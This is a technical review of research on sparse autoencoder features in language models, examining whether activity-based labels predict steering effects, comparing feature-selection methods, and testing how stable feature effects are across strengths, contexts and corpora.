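If labels based on activity were a good guide to effects, SAEs with more accurate labels should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They used five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

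Each SAE's interpretability score was the average detection accuracy of automated labels for 100 random features, with 14 test passages per feature. The researchers then steered with the same 100 features and scored the results by AxBench's rule, using each feature's label as the target concept.

Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of SAEs by label quality matches their ranking by steering performance. It is the share of pairs of SAEs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Across 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54, and there was no clear link among SAEs with 160 or more active features per token.

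A test on individual features was less favourable to labels. Compared with ignoring label quality, steering with only the 10% of features with the most accurate labels lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and by 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but raised it by 10% on the Qwen model.

Vague labels may account for part of this. In one of the paper's examples, the label of a feature for the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions predicted the feature's activity perfectly, but the feature's steering score was zero. In contrast, a feature labelled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" had a steering score of 1.32, although its label was right only 57% of the time. The sample text for that feature reports that The Body Shop plans to open a new branch. Almost any sentence contains words related to actions or processes, so a judge will find them in the output whether or not the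 feature caused them, while a precise label is easier to get wrong.

### Delta Token Confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose their own test for choosing features, which ignores both labels and token lists. It measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. For a set of next-token probabilities, they define

C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j,

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. They got the best results with k = 1, so that C is simply the negative logarithm of the highest probability. *Delta Token Confidence* is C with the feature amplified minus C without it, on the prompt "From my experience,". Suppose that the most likely token normally has a probability of 0.2 and steering produces one with 0.8. C falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. A feature that makes the model less certain produces a positive change. Large changes in either direction indicate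 a strong effect, so the researchers ranked features from both ends.

| Steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but the figures in the table correspond to improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52 figure matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, those gains were 146% and 75%.

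Even the smaller improvements may be overstated. For each SAE, the researchers formed sets from each end of the ranking, using either one to five features or the most extreme 1% to 20%. They steered with these sets and kept the best. Picking the best of many small sets raises the score even if the ranking is useless, because some sets will do well by luck. The sets chosen by output score were the same size, but equal size alone doesn't remove this advantage.

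After the selection, τ between interpretability and steering fell from 0.30 to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that label quality and steering are least related among the most useful features. However, they compared the selected features' steering scores with the interpretability score of the whole SAE. An average over a few features is also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Their result still shows that the average quality of an SAE's labels poorly predicts how well its best few features steer.

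### Labels from people's own tags

Jørgensen and Hansen blame AxBench's results on the labels but reach a different conclusion about activity. They replaced the automated labels with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums. A post about a baseball league might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". The researchers used eleven forums on subjects such as biology, cooking, law and sports, and treated every SAE feature as a simple classifier of tags. For each forum, their procedure was as follows:

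1. Run every post, with its comments, through the model and the SAE, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Let a feature predict a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold, and try thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. Score each pair of feature and tag by a version of F1, at the best threshold.
4. Discard tags that appear on too few posts, with 50 as the minimum.
5. Discard features with an output score below 0.001.
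6. Keep the 50 highest-scoring pairs.

Ordinary F1 is hard to compare between tags because it depends on how common a tag is. The researchers therefore used a calibrated version,

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π)).

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct predictions of the tag, false alarms and missed posts. π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is the share used in the score for every tag, set at 0.001. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and that using a feature to predict the tag gives 60 correct predictions and 10 false alarms. Ordinary F1 is 120 / (120 + 10 + 40) = 0.71. Because w is about 10, each false alarm counts about ten times in the calibrated score, which is 0.46. The measure favours features that are rarely active on other subjects, even if they miss some posts about their own.

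The researchers applied the procedure to layers 17 and 32 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tuned its settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fairer test. On several forums, the average steering score was close to the LoRA result from AxBench and far above the scores of published Neuronpedia labels. Prompting still did better overall, but most of its lead disappeared when the researchers looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer.

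When the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French with an "alcohol" feature turned up, it answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5. When the model was asked for the history of Walt Disney with an ornithology feature turned up, it described a plain, mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this text zero because it judged that the concept of ornithology was absent. Jørgensen and Hansen list several such mistakes, which suggests that AxBench sometimes underrates features.

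Some of the gain comes from using easier concepts. Prompting also did better with Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia labels, probably because "baseball" is a simpler instruction than "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier concepts alone would not have closed the gap with prompting.

The steering strength is a second confound, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose it separately for each feature. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, although Wang and colleagues say it tuned the strength for each. The most useful check is Jørgensen and Hansen's own baseline, which used 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and gave results largely consistent with AxBench's. If they also tuned the strength for each of these features, tuning can't explain the improvement, but the paper isn't explicit about whether they did.

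Leaving out the fifth step, the output score, lowered the steering scores only modestly, even though it is the only part of the procedure that measures effects. The features chosen without it also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. So a method based entirely on activity found features with the effects that their labels named. This is the most puzzling result, and it surprised the researchers too.

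This is hard to reconcile with the view that activity is the wrong basis for choosing features. The explanation may be how the procedure uses activity. Automated labels usually come from a few dozen short passages, while this procedure requires a feature to be active on a topic across whole posts and inactive on other topics. A feature active on a large share of the words in posts about baseball may also keep the model on that subject when it writes. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, activity measured directly on a task also predicted effects well.

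The result may not extend far beyond topics or beyond Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs and could not steer it well. They don't recommend feature steering for products because they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is mainly useful for confirming what a feature represents.

### Why activity can mislead about effects

A feature can track a behaviour perfectly and still have no influence on it. Guo, Li and Chen show this mathematically in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026). In their example, two numbers in a model's activation are always equal on natural text, but the model's output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first number predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising that number by one will raise the output by one. However, raising the first number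 alone does not change the output.

Additional natural text would not reveal the mistake, because the two numbers never differ in such text. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if steering moves activations in a direction in which natural prompts do not vary, data from those prompts are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof covers every score computed from activity and outputs alone, including correlations and probe coefficients.

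Someone with access to the model's internals can use its *gradient*, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each number of the activation. Guo and colleagues define a feature's *attribution* for a planned intervention as

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where H is the activation, F(H) the output of interest, ∇F(H) the gradient and Δ(H) the change that the operator plans to make. E stands for the average over prompts. In the example with two numbers, the gradient for the first number is zero, so the attribution is zero too. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt.

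They compared these predictions with measured effects on the log-probability of the right answer. The models were GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks included naming a country's capital and subtracting two-digit numbers. For small steering steps, the measured effect almost exactly matched the attribution. Probe coefficients were too large by a median factor of about 130 to 400, depending on the model.

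For ablations, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a measurable effect, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe's figure is below the 50% expected by chance mainly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for features that are active only on earlier tokens. In about 30% to 37% of the cases on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted a negligible effect for a feature with a real attribution. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

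The choice of score also affected which features looked best. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers asked which score ranked first the feature with the largest steering effect at a realistic strength:

| Score | Picked the most effective feature |
|---|---|
| Attribution | 16 of 28 |
| FDFI, a measure of feature importance that allows for overlap between features | 3 of 28 |
| Size of the probe coefficient | 1 of 28 |

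The candidates in this test were features that FDFI had already selected. In a separate test, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. In most combinations, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by differences in average activity. Their advantage over sets chosen by FDFI was less consistent and reversed on Gemma 2 2B.

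Attribution has limits as a replacement for labels. The operator has to specify an output in advance, which is easy for "the answer is Turkish" and hard for "the model is being deceptive". Attribution also predicts the effects of small changes to a feature's activity. At strengths up to the feature's highest observed activity, the predicted effect nearly always had the right sign. At five times that level, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half the prediction's size in most cases. Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. Operators therefore still need to test a feature found by attribution at the strength they intend to use.

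### Repairing the catalogue or keeping the part that works

Most of the improvements in this research come from using fewer features. How many survive depends on the method:

| Method | What remains |
|---|---|
| Output score of at least 0.01 | about 40% of a random sample from all layers |
| Delta Token Confidence | for each SAE, one to five features or the most extreme 1% to 20% |
| Stack Exchange tags | at most 50 pairs of feature and tag per forum |
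| Attribution | up to ten features per task |

The good steering scores apply only to the few features that were selected. The SAEs behind the third row have about 131,000 features each, so 50 pairs use at most 0.04% of them. Even if all eleven forums yielded different features, the total would be about 0.4%. The other 99.6% may still be useful, since the number 50 was a choice and Stack Exchange covers only some subjects.

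Filtering features by their effects is enough for an operator who can use any feature that works, such as a researcher planning a demonstration. It is less helpful to an operator who needs to suppress one particular behaviour, because the feature for that behaviour may be among those discarded. This operator can learn from filtering that a labelled feature steers poorly, but filtering doesn't supply a better one. Higher average scores among the remaining features are not evidence that more concepts have become controllable.

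Relabelling could make more of the catalogue useful, since some features have strong effects but misleading labels. The best evidence for this comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, but they took their labels from people's tags on text that activates the features rather than from the features' effects. The main attraction of a catalogue is that nobody has to collect examples first, and their method needs at least 50 tagged posts for each concept. For comparison, AxBench computed its simplest steering vectors from 72 examples.

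If an operator has to collect examples anyway, a catalogue is worth using only if it produces better results from them. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared ordinary steering vectors, computed from contrasting examples, with features selected because their average activity differed most between such examples. On Llama 2 7B, steering with the features made the output less toxic in 81% of tests, compared with 68% for the ordinary vector. For changing sentiment, the figures were 60% and 45%. On Gemma 2 2B the advantage was only three to four percentage points, and in a test of conflicting knowledge the ordinary vector was slightly better.

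These selections combine many features and use no labels, so they are evidence that the SAE's directions are useful for steering. Ranking the features by activity did not always select the best set. When Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features on Gemma 2 2B and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original 100. To improve the selection, they added features whose directions are close to those of top-ranked ones, reasoning that an SAE often splits one concept among several features. This raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them.

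## Whether a feature has one effect across strengths and contexts

Labelling a feature by its effects helps an operator only if those effects are stable. If turning a feature up slightly makes a model apologise but turning it up further makes it philosophise, or if the same change promotes "France" after one prompt and "Spanish" after another, a label written from one steering run would be wrong for the next. Researchers who want to relabel catalogues by effect therefore need effects that hold within limits a label can state. If effects have no such limits, the case against labels is stronger than critics usually claim, because no labelling procedure could fix the problem. The selection methods described so far do little to settle whether effects are stable. The output score, for instance, uses one neutral prompt and one steering strength.

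### A grid of strengths and conditions

People usually check a label by steering with one feature at one strength. This tests only one cell of what Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call a *steering grid*. The columns are steering strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification. The rows are what an operator can add to the activation: one feature's direction, the summed directions of several features, or a random direction that changes the activation by about the same amount.

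They filled in parts of this grid for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model open-ended questions, such as what question fascinates it, and practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. On the open-ended questions, each model repeatedly used a narrow vocabulary. Qwen used words from the philosophy of mind, such as "consciousness" and "reality". The researchers ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on these answers than on the other answers, and labelled features based on the answers that activated them most.

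One high-ranking Qwen feature got the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the answers often began with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. To test the label, the researchers asked eight questions about the model's identity and collected 12 answers to each at five strengths:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
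| Answers that a standard detector flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, compared with unsteered answers | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with varied wording and no repeated five-word phrase | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Turning the feature down removes disclaimers, which fits the label (left half of the table). Turning it up should produce at least as many disclaimers as before, but at +500 most of them disappeared (right half). The model's answer to whether it was sentient now described it as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and contemplative words like these rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

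However, most of the answers at +500 repeat whole phrases, and only 12 of the 96 met the researchers' criteria for intact text. The standard detector misses this kind of repetition because it looks only for one word six times in a row, a long run of one character, or a very short answer.

When the text is damaged, a falling rate is weak evidence that a feature has a second effect, such as switching the answers to another subject. With another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of answers containing philosophical words stayed near 50% at strengths up to +500 and fell to 1.4% at +1000, but 89% of the answers at +1000 were loops or gibberish. A feature labelled as being about humans creating art behaved more as a steering control should. The share of answers with philosophical words rose from zero at −1000 to 98.6% at +500, with almost no broken text.

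The disclaimer feature may also have had a poor label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed Claude Opus 4.7 the four answers that most activated the feature, without saying where the answers came from. In two independent runs, Claude described them as introspective reflection on personal thoughts and never mentioned disclaimers. An operator with that label would have expected something like the contemplative voice at +500. When Claude labelled the answers produced at +500, it added that the contemplative framing applied to any topic. But those answers included recipes and car repairs, while the first set were all answers to introspective questions, so the first labels could hardly have mentioned other topics.

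### The "we" voice in Gemma

The clearer case is a Gemma feature whose label combines AI self-disclaimers with comparisons between AI and humans. The researchers steered with it on three open-ended questions and collected 36 answers at each strength. They counted an answer as having a "we" voice if its first three sentences contained at least two words such as "we" or "our", and more of these than words such as "I" or "my".

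| Steering strength | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 61.1% | 77.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
| "We" voice | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At −200, the answers were as varied as unsteered text, and 89% were intact. One began, "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". Damage to the text can't explain this change, and an operator would not expect it from the label.

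Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but judging from their figures, the two mostly occur together. If every answer at −200 has the "we" voice and 61% have a disclaimer, then 61% have both. Turning the feature down does reduce disclaimers, so the label is correct but incomplete. A single run at −100 would have revealed the second effect without a sweep of many strengths, provided that someone read the answers instead of only counting disclaimers.

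### Turning down several features together

An SAE often splits one concept among several features, so an operator may want to suppress several at once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried this on Qwen with the disclaimer feature, a feature for philosophy of mind and a feature for wonder and the cosmos, whose directions are nearly at right angles. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left the practical answers intact, but suppressing all three at −500 produced texts with the outline of a recipe and invented codes in place of the content, under headings such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". They suggest that the model can make up for one missing feature with the other two, but can't replace all three.

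Subtracting the three directions together at −500 also changes the activation by more, about 955 units, which is nearly twice the change from one feature. The researchers therefore compared the three features with the philosophy feature alone at −1000 and with 50 random directions at −1000. They also suppressed five unrelated sets of three features, chosen so that their directions add up to about the same length.

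| Subtracted from the activation | Answers with invented codes | Answers flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together, at −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone, at −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% |
| Random directions, at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% |
| Five unrelated sets of three features, at −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% |

Seven cases are not many, but the gap between the three features and the random directions is much too large to be chance. The gap remains if only the soup recipes are counted (4 of 12 against 2 of 400), so the size of the change can't explain the invented codes. The control does not show that random directions are harmless. On Qwen, the standard detector flagged answers from the random directions twice as often as answers from the three features. The comparison with the philosophy feature alone is less certain, because the confidence intervals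 for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap.

On Gemma, the corresponding damage appeared when the researchers turned three features up. At +200, the detector flagged 58% of the practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of equal size and none for one of the features alone. On Llama, suppressing three features broke 21% of the practical answers, while suppressing one at the same strength broke none. But suppressing that one feature hard enough to match the total change broke 12.5% and reduced the variety of words just as much. So most of the extra damage on Llama may come from the larger change, although random directions of that size broke nothing. An operator who has tested several features one at a time doesn't know what happens when they are suppressed together.

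### How common such switches are

The evidence that a feature's label can change rests on one clear example and one partly coherent one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for more. They steered with each of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features at five strengths, generating eight answers to each of six prompts at each strength, or 12,000 in total. They decided in advance to flag a feature if steering sharply reduced the use of words typical of it while the text did not break down and stayed fairly predictable to the unsteered model.

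The rule flagged one feature, whose steered answers were strings of words separated by commas. It missed the disclaimer feature that had prompted the search. That feature's typical words became more frequent at +500, but the steered text was far less predictable than the rule allowed. The predictability test favoured the wrong kind of answer because repetitive text is easier to predict than text in a new voice. The researchers then ranked the results by how much the vocabulary had changed. AI judges examined the ten largest changes that passed an improved check for broken text and rejected them all as degenerate.

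The screen found no further coherent switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen rightly attribute this to Qwen, whose text is already repetitive at the strengths that change its voice, and give no estimate of how common switches are. The result doesn't support the idea that most features have a second effect, but it also can't show that second effects are rare in models that tolerate stronger steering. Llama is one candidate for a better test, since its variety of words was still slightly above normal when it was steered with its top-ranked feature at the highest strength.

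### The same feature in many contexts

A feature's effect may also change from one prompt to the next while the strength stays the same. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this with a method they call *Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis*. They take up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active and ablate it in each. Let s be the function that turns an activation into the model's scores for every possible next token, by running all the later layers. The effect of removing feature f in one context is

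Δ = s(x̂ − z_f d_f) − s(x̂).

Both terms start from the SAE's reconstruction x̂, so its reconstruction error can't distort the comparison. The change at the SAE's own layer always lies along d_f, so if the effects on the output point in different directions, the later layers must cause the difference.

The effects from all contexts form a cloud of points in the space of token scores. The researchers scale every effect to length one, so that only its direction counts, and compute the average cosine similarity between pairs. They then assign the cloud to the first of these shapes that fits:

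| Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ray | removing the feature changes the scores in nearly the same direction everywhere (average cosine of at least 0.8) |
| Axis | the effects lie along one line, but at least 15% of contexts point each way |
| Mixture | the contexts fall into a few groups, each with its own direction |
| Low-dimensional | the effects, or their deviations from the average, vary within a few directions |
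| Diffuse or undefined | no simple shape fits |

Suppose that removing a feature raises the score of one token in two contexts and lowers it by the same amount in two others. Of the six pairs of effects, two have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3, even though all four effects lie along one line. An operator who suppressed this feature would get the intended result in two of these contexts and the opposite result in the other two.

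Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on what a feature does. They call a feature *value-like* if it is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the country France. They call it *pointer-like* if it supports an operation on whatever is in the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Removing a copying feature should therefore affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

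They tested three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, all at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The value-like features were ones that a search procedure had picked for changing the country the model associates with a city. The pointer-like features were those active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying, applying made-up rules and translating words. The pointer-like features matter to these tasks. Ablating nine of them together in one SAE reduced accuracy on a task of matching words to labels from 100% to 18%, compared with 94% after ablating nine other features that were similarly active.

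| SAE type | Value-like features with enough data | Of these, rays | Of these, low-dimensional | Pointer-like features | Of these, rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% | 135 | 0 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% | 50 | 1 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% | 54 | 2 |

(The pointer-like totals count a feature once for each task in which it qualified. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of active features, and Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of detail.)

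Features in both groups very rarely had an effect in a single consistent direction. Value-like features had low-dimensional effects much more often than pointer-like ones, for which only 3 of 239 cases did. The table leaves out the 40% to 59% of selected value-like features that had fewer than eight usable contexts.

These figures may understate how reliable steering is, because the standard for a ray is strict. Suppose each effect is the sum of a part shared by all contexts and an equally long part specific to its own context, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The average cosine between effects is then 0.5, far below the threshold of 0.8, even though removing the feature moves the output along the shared part every time. To reach the threshold, the specific part can be at most half as long as the shared one. A feature could also reliably suppress the word on its label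 and still fail, because the measure covers the whole vocabulary.

The two groups are also loosely defined. The search procedure picked 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, almost a fifth of the set, and probably not all of them represent facts about countries. The pointer-like features had to be active across prompts with many different answers, so varied effects were likely from the start. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural strength and looked only at the next token. Operators often turn a feature far up in contexts where it was inactive, and the experiment doesn't test that.

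A pointer-like feature can have effects that vary widely across contexts and still have an accurate label. A list of promoted words can't describe a copying feature, because the words change with the prompt, but "copies the word that followed this phrase earlier" could be true in every context. Testing that label requires checking whether steering strengthens or weakens the copying, which neither a token list nor a judge looking for a fixed concept would reveal.

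### Ordinary steering vectors also vary

Much of this variation is unrelated to catalogues. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors computed by difference in means, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. For each question, they measured how much higher the model scored the answer showing the behaviour than the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths, some negative, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

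The slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and in several sets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Part of this variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these options when computing the vectors. The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

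Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern in 36 such sets on Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share varying from 3% to 50% by behaviour. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models that were old by 2026.

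Braun and colleagues also found that steering had larger effects, and moved fewer questions the wrong way, when the activation differences from individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, so disagreement among these differences is a useful warning sign. Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun (2026) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering fails when a single straight direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour. Steering with an SAE feature also adds a single direction, so the same argument applies to it.

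Conversely, several directions can produce the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 with one another, but worked about equally well on average. Finding a feature that produces a behaviour therefore doesn't show that it is the only way to produce it.

None of these studies steered with features and vectors on the same inputs, so they don't show which method's effects vary more. But variation is easier to notice with a vector, because the person computing it has examples of the behaviour, and can measure how well they agree and set some aside for testing. Someone who picks a feature by its label has only a few words, which don't indicate that the effect might reverse on some prompts. A catalogue could publish the spread of each feature's effects, because Hoang and colleagues'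 measurements require only contexts in which the feature is active, not examples of a named behaviour.

### What a true label would contain

A label that gives only a concept implies that the effect is the same at every strength and in every context. A more accurate entry would state where its author tested the effect and what happened there. For the Gemma feature, the figures from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen would support something like this:

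- **Tested on:** three open-ended questions, 12 answers each
- **−100 to −200:** fewer disclaimers (78% to 61% of answers, normally 97%); "we" voice in 86% to 100%
- **+100 to +200:** no change in disclaimers
- **−400 and +400:** repetitive text
- **On practical questions:** no broken answers from −400 to +200; 39% broken at +400
- **With features 13700 and 11444 also turned up:** 58% of practical answers broken at +200

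An entry like this is less convenient to search than the label "AI self-disclaimer" and takes much more work to write. The 50-feature screen took 240 answers per feature. At that rate, covering the roughly 32,000 features in the same SAE would take nearly eight million answers, and six prompts are still a small sample of the contexts in which people use a chatbot. A more realistic approach would be to write such entries only for features that someone intends to use.

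Whether it is worth writing short labels from features' effects depends on how often those labels hold at other strengths and in other contexts, which nobody has measured on a large model. Researchers could do this with existing catalogues, since Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope both include SAEs for chat-tuned models with 27 billion parameters. They would pick features at random instead of taking the top of a ranking, and steer with each at several positive and negative strengths on varied prompts. They would write each label from the effects at half of the strengths and kinds of prompt. People who don't know which answers are steered would then judge whether the label describes the effects in the other half. Researchers would also steer with random directions of equal size to estimate how much of the change any disturbance would cause, and people would need to check the text for repetition.

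If most labels passed over a wide range of strengths, the small models would explain much of the trouble, and relabelling a catalogue would be worth the effort. If many labels failed while the text was still coherent, operators would have to test each feature in the setting where they meant to use it, and could use published labels only to choose which features to try.

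## Whether labels and effects hold on text unlike that used to find them

Operators almost never use a feature on the text behind its label. The label usually comes from a few dozen short passages of web text, while the operator may want to steer or monitor a chatbot's conversations, some of them in Polish. When a feature disappoints there, the usual diagnosis is distribution shift, but that phrase covers several changes that break different things:

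| What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| from a feature's strongest examples to the rest of its activity | the label describes only the strongest examples |
| from one corpus to another | the feature responds to something else in the new corpus |
| from the SAE's training text to the text of use | the SAE has no feature for the concept |
| from a base model to its chat-tuned version | the feature becomes active in other contexts |
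| from the prompts used to choose a feature to new prompts | the feature suits only the first set of prompts |

Someone who finds a feature in a base-model SAE and uses it on a deployed chatbot may make all of these changes at once. Most experiments involve only one or two of them, which makes it easier to tell which change causes the damage.

### The weaker activity of the same feature

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's top-activating examples describe its weaker activations poorly. A small experiment from May 2026 gave a much worse result. The experimenter drew 40 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 27B, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each feature from its five strongest examples, and tested the labels on the next ten. With 20 passages per label, a second Claude model did little better than guessing on detection and fuzzing.

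One feature's label was about Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods. The three strongest examples discussed Redbubble, but the fourth looked like a page from a honey shop, the seventh was a note about a software fix, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

This experiment is a good reason not to label a feature from five examples, but a poor estimate of how often labels fail. If its result were typical, most labels would be nearly worthless, because even a feature's fifteenth strongest example is usually close to the top of its range. Larger studies, however, report typical detection accuracies of around 0.75. Two other sets of labels in the experiment, written from different material, also scored close to chance, so the scoring itself may have been faulty. Running the same scoring on features whose labels are known to fit would have helped to settle this. The features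 also needed only 15 recorded examples to qualify, so rare ones may have been barely active on their last few.

### One neuron with three meanings

The best-known warning about changing the corpus is older than SAEs for language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early Google language model that represents each sentence by 768 numbers in its last layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, they report these patterns:

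| Collection | Sentences that most activate neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| questions from the website Quora | ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | describe an event and open with its date |
| novels | have someone take an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who saw only one of these collections could have confidently labelled the neuron, but the label would have failed on the other two.

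To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, but this average seems to rest on few cases, because the counts for the four collections add up to only 25 sets for neurons.

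The result for random directions is more troubling, because if top examples form a pattern for almost any direction, a pattern is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. Korznikov and colleagues later found something similar in SAEs with random detectors.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the way sentences are arranged in the model's activations. Each collection occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier can tell from the activation which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours and share a subject, even if the direction does not represent that subject. In the same way, the ten northernmost towns in Italy have many German speakers and the ten northernmost towns in Japan have heavy snow, although neither trait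 is part of the meaning of "north".

Unusual sentences only partly explain the illusion. The most isolated 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of that collection's top examples, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most isolated 10%.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activity into five bands and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest band to the highest. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

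SAE features may be less prone to the illusion because they are inactive on most text. A feature for questions about songs could be inactive on novels, whereas every neuron has a highest value in any collection of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a mixed corpus also helps. It studied neurons that promote a particular next word, and their top examples came from at least two different kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind.

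### The same meaning in another language or alphabet

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Serbian text to test whether SAE labels hold when the script changes but the meaning doesn't. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other by fixed rules without changing a word. This allows a cleaner comparison than using two different corpora, which usually differ in subject matter too.

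The features themselves carried over fairly well. When the same content appeared in different languages, alphabets or wordings, the average overlap between the sets of active features was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for a random baseline. Overlap here is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. If both texts activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 56% of them.

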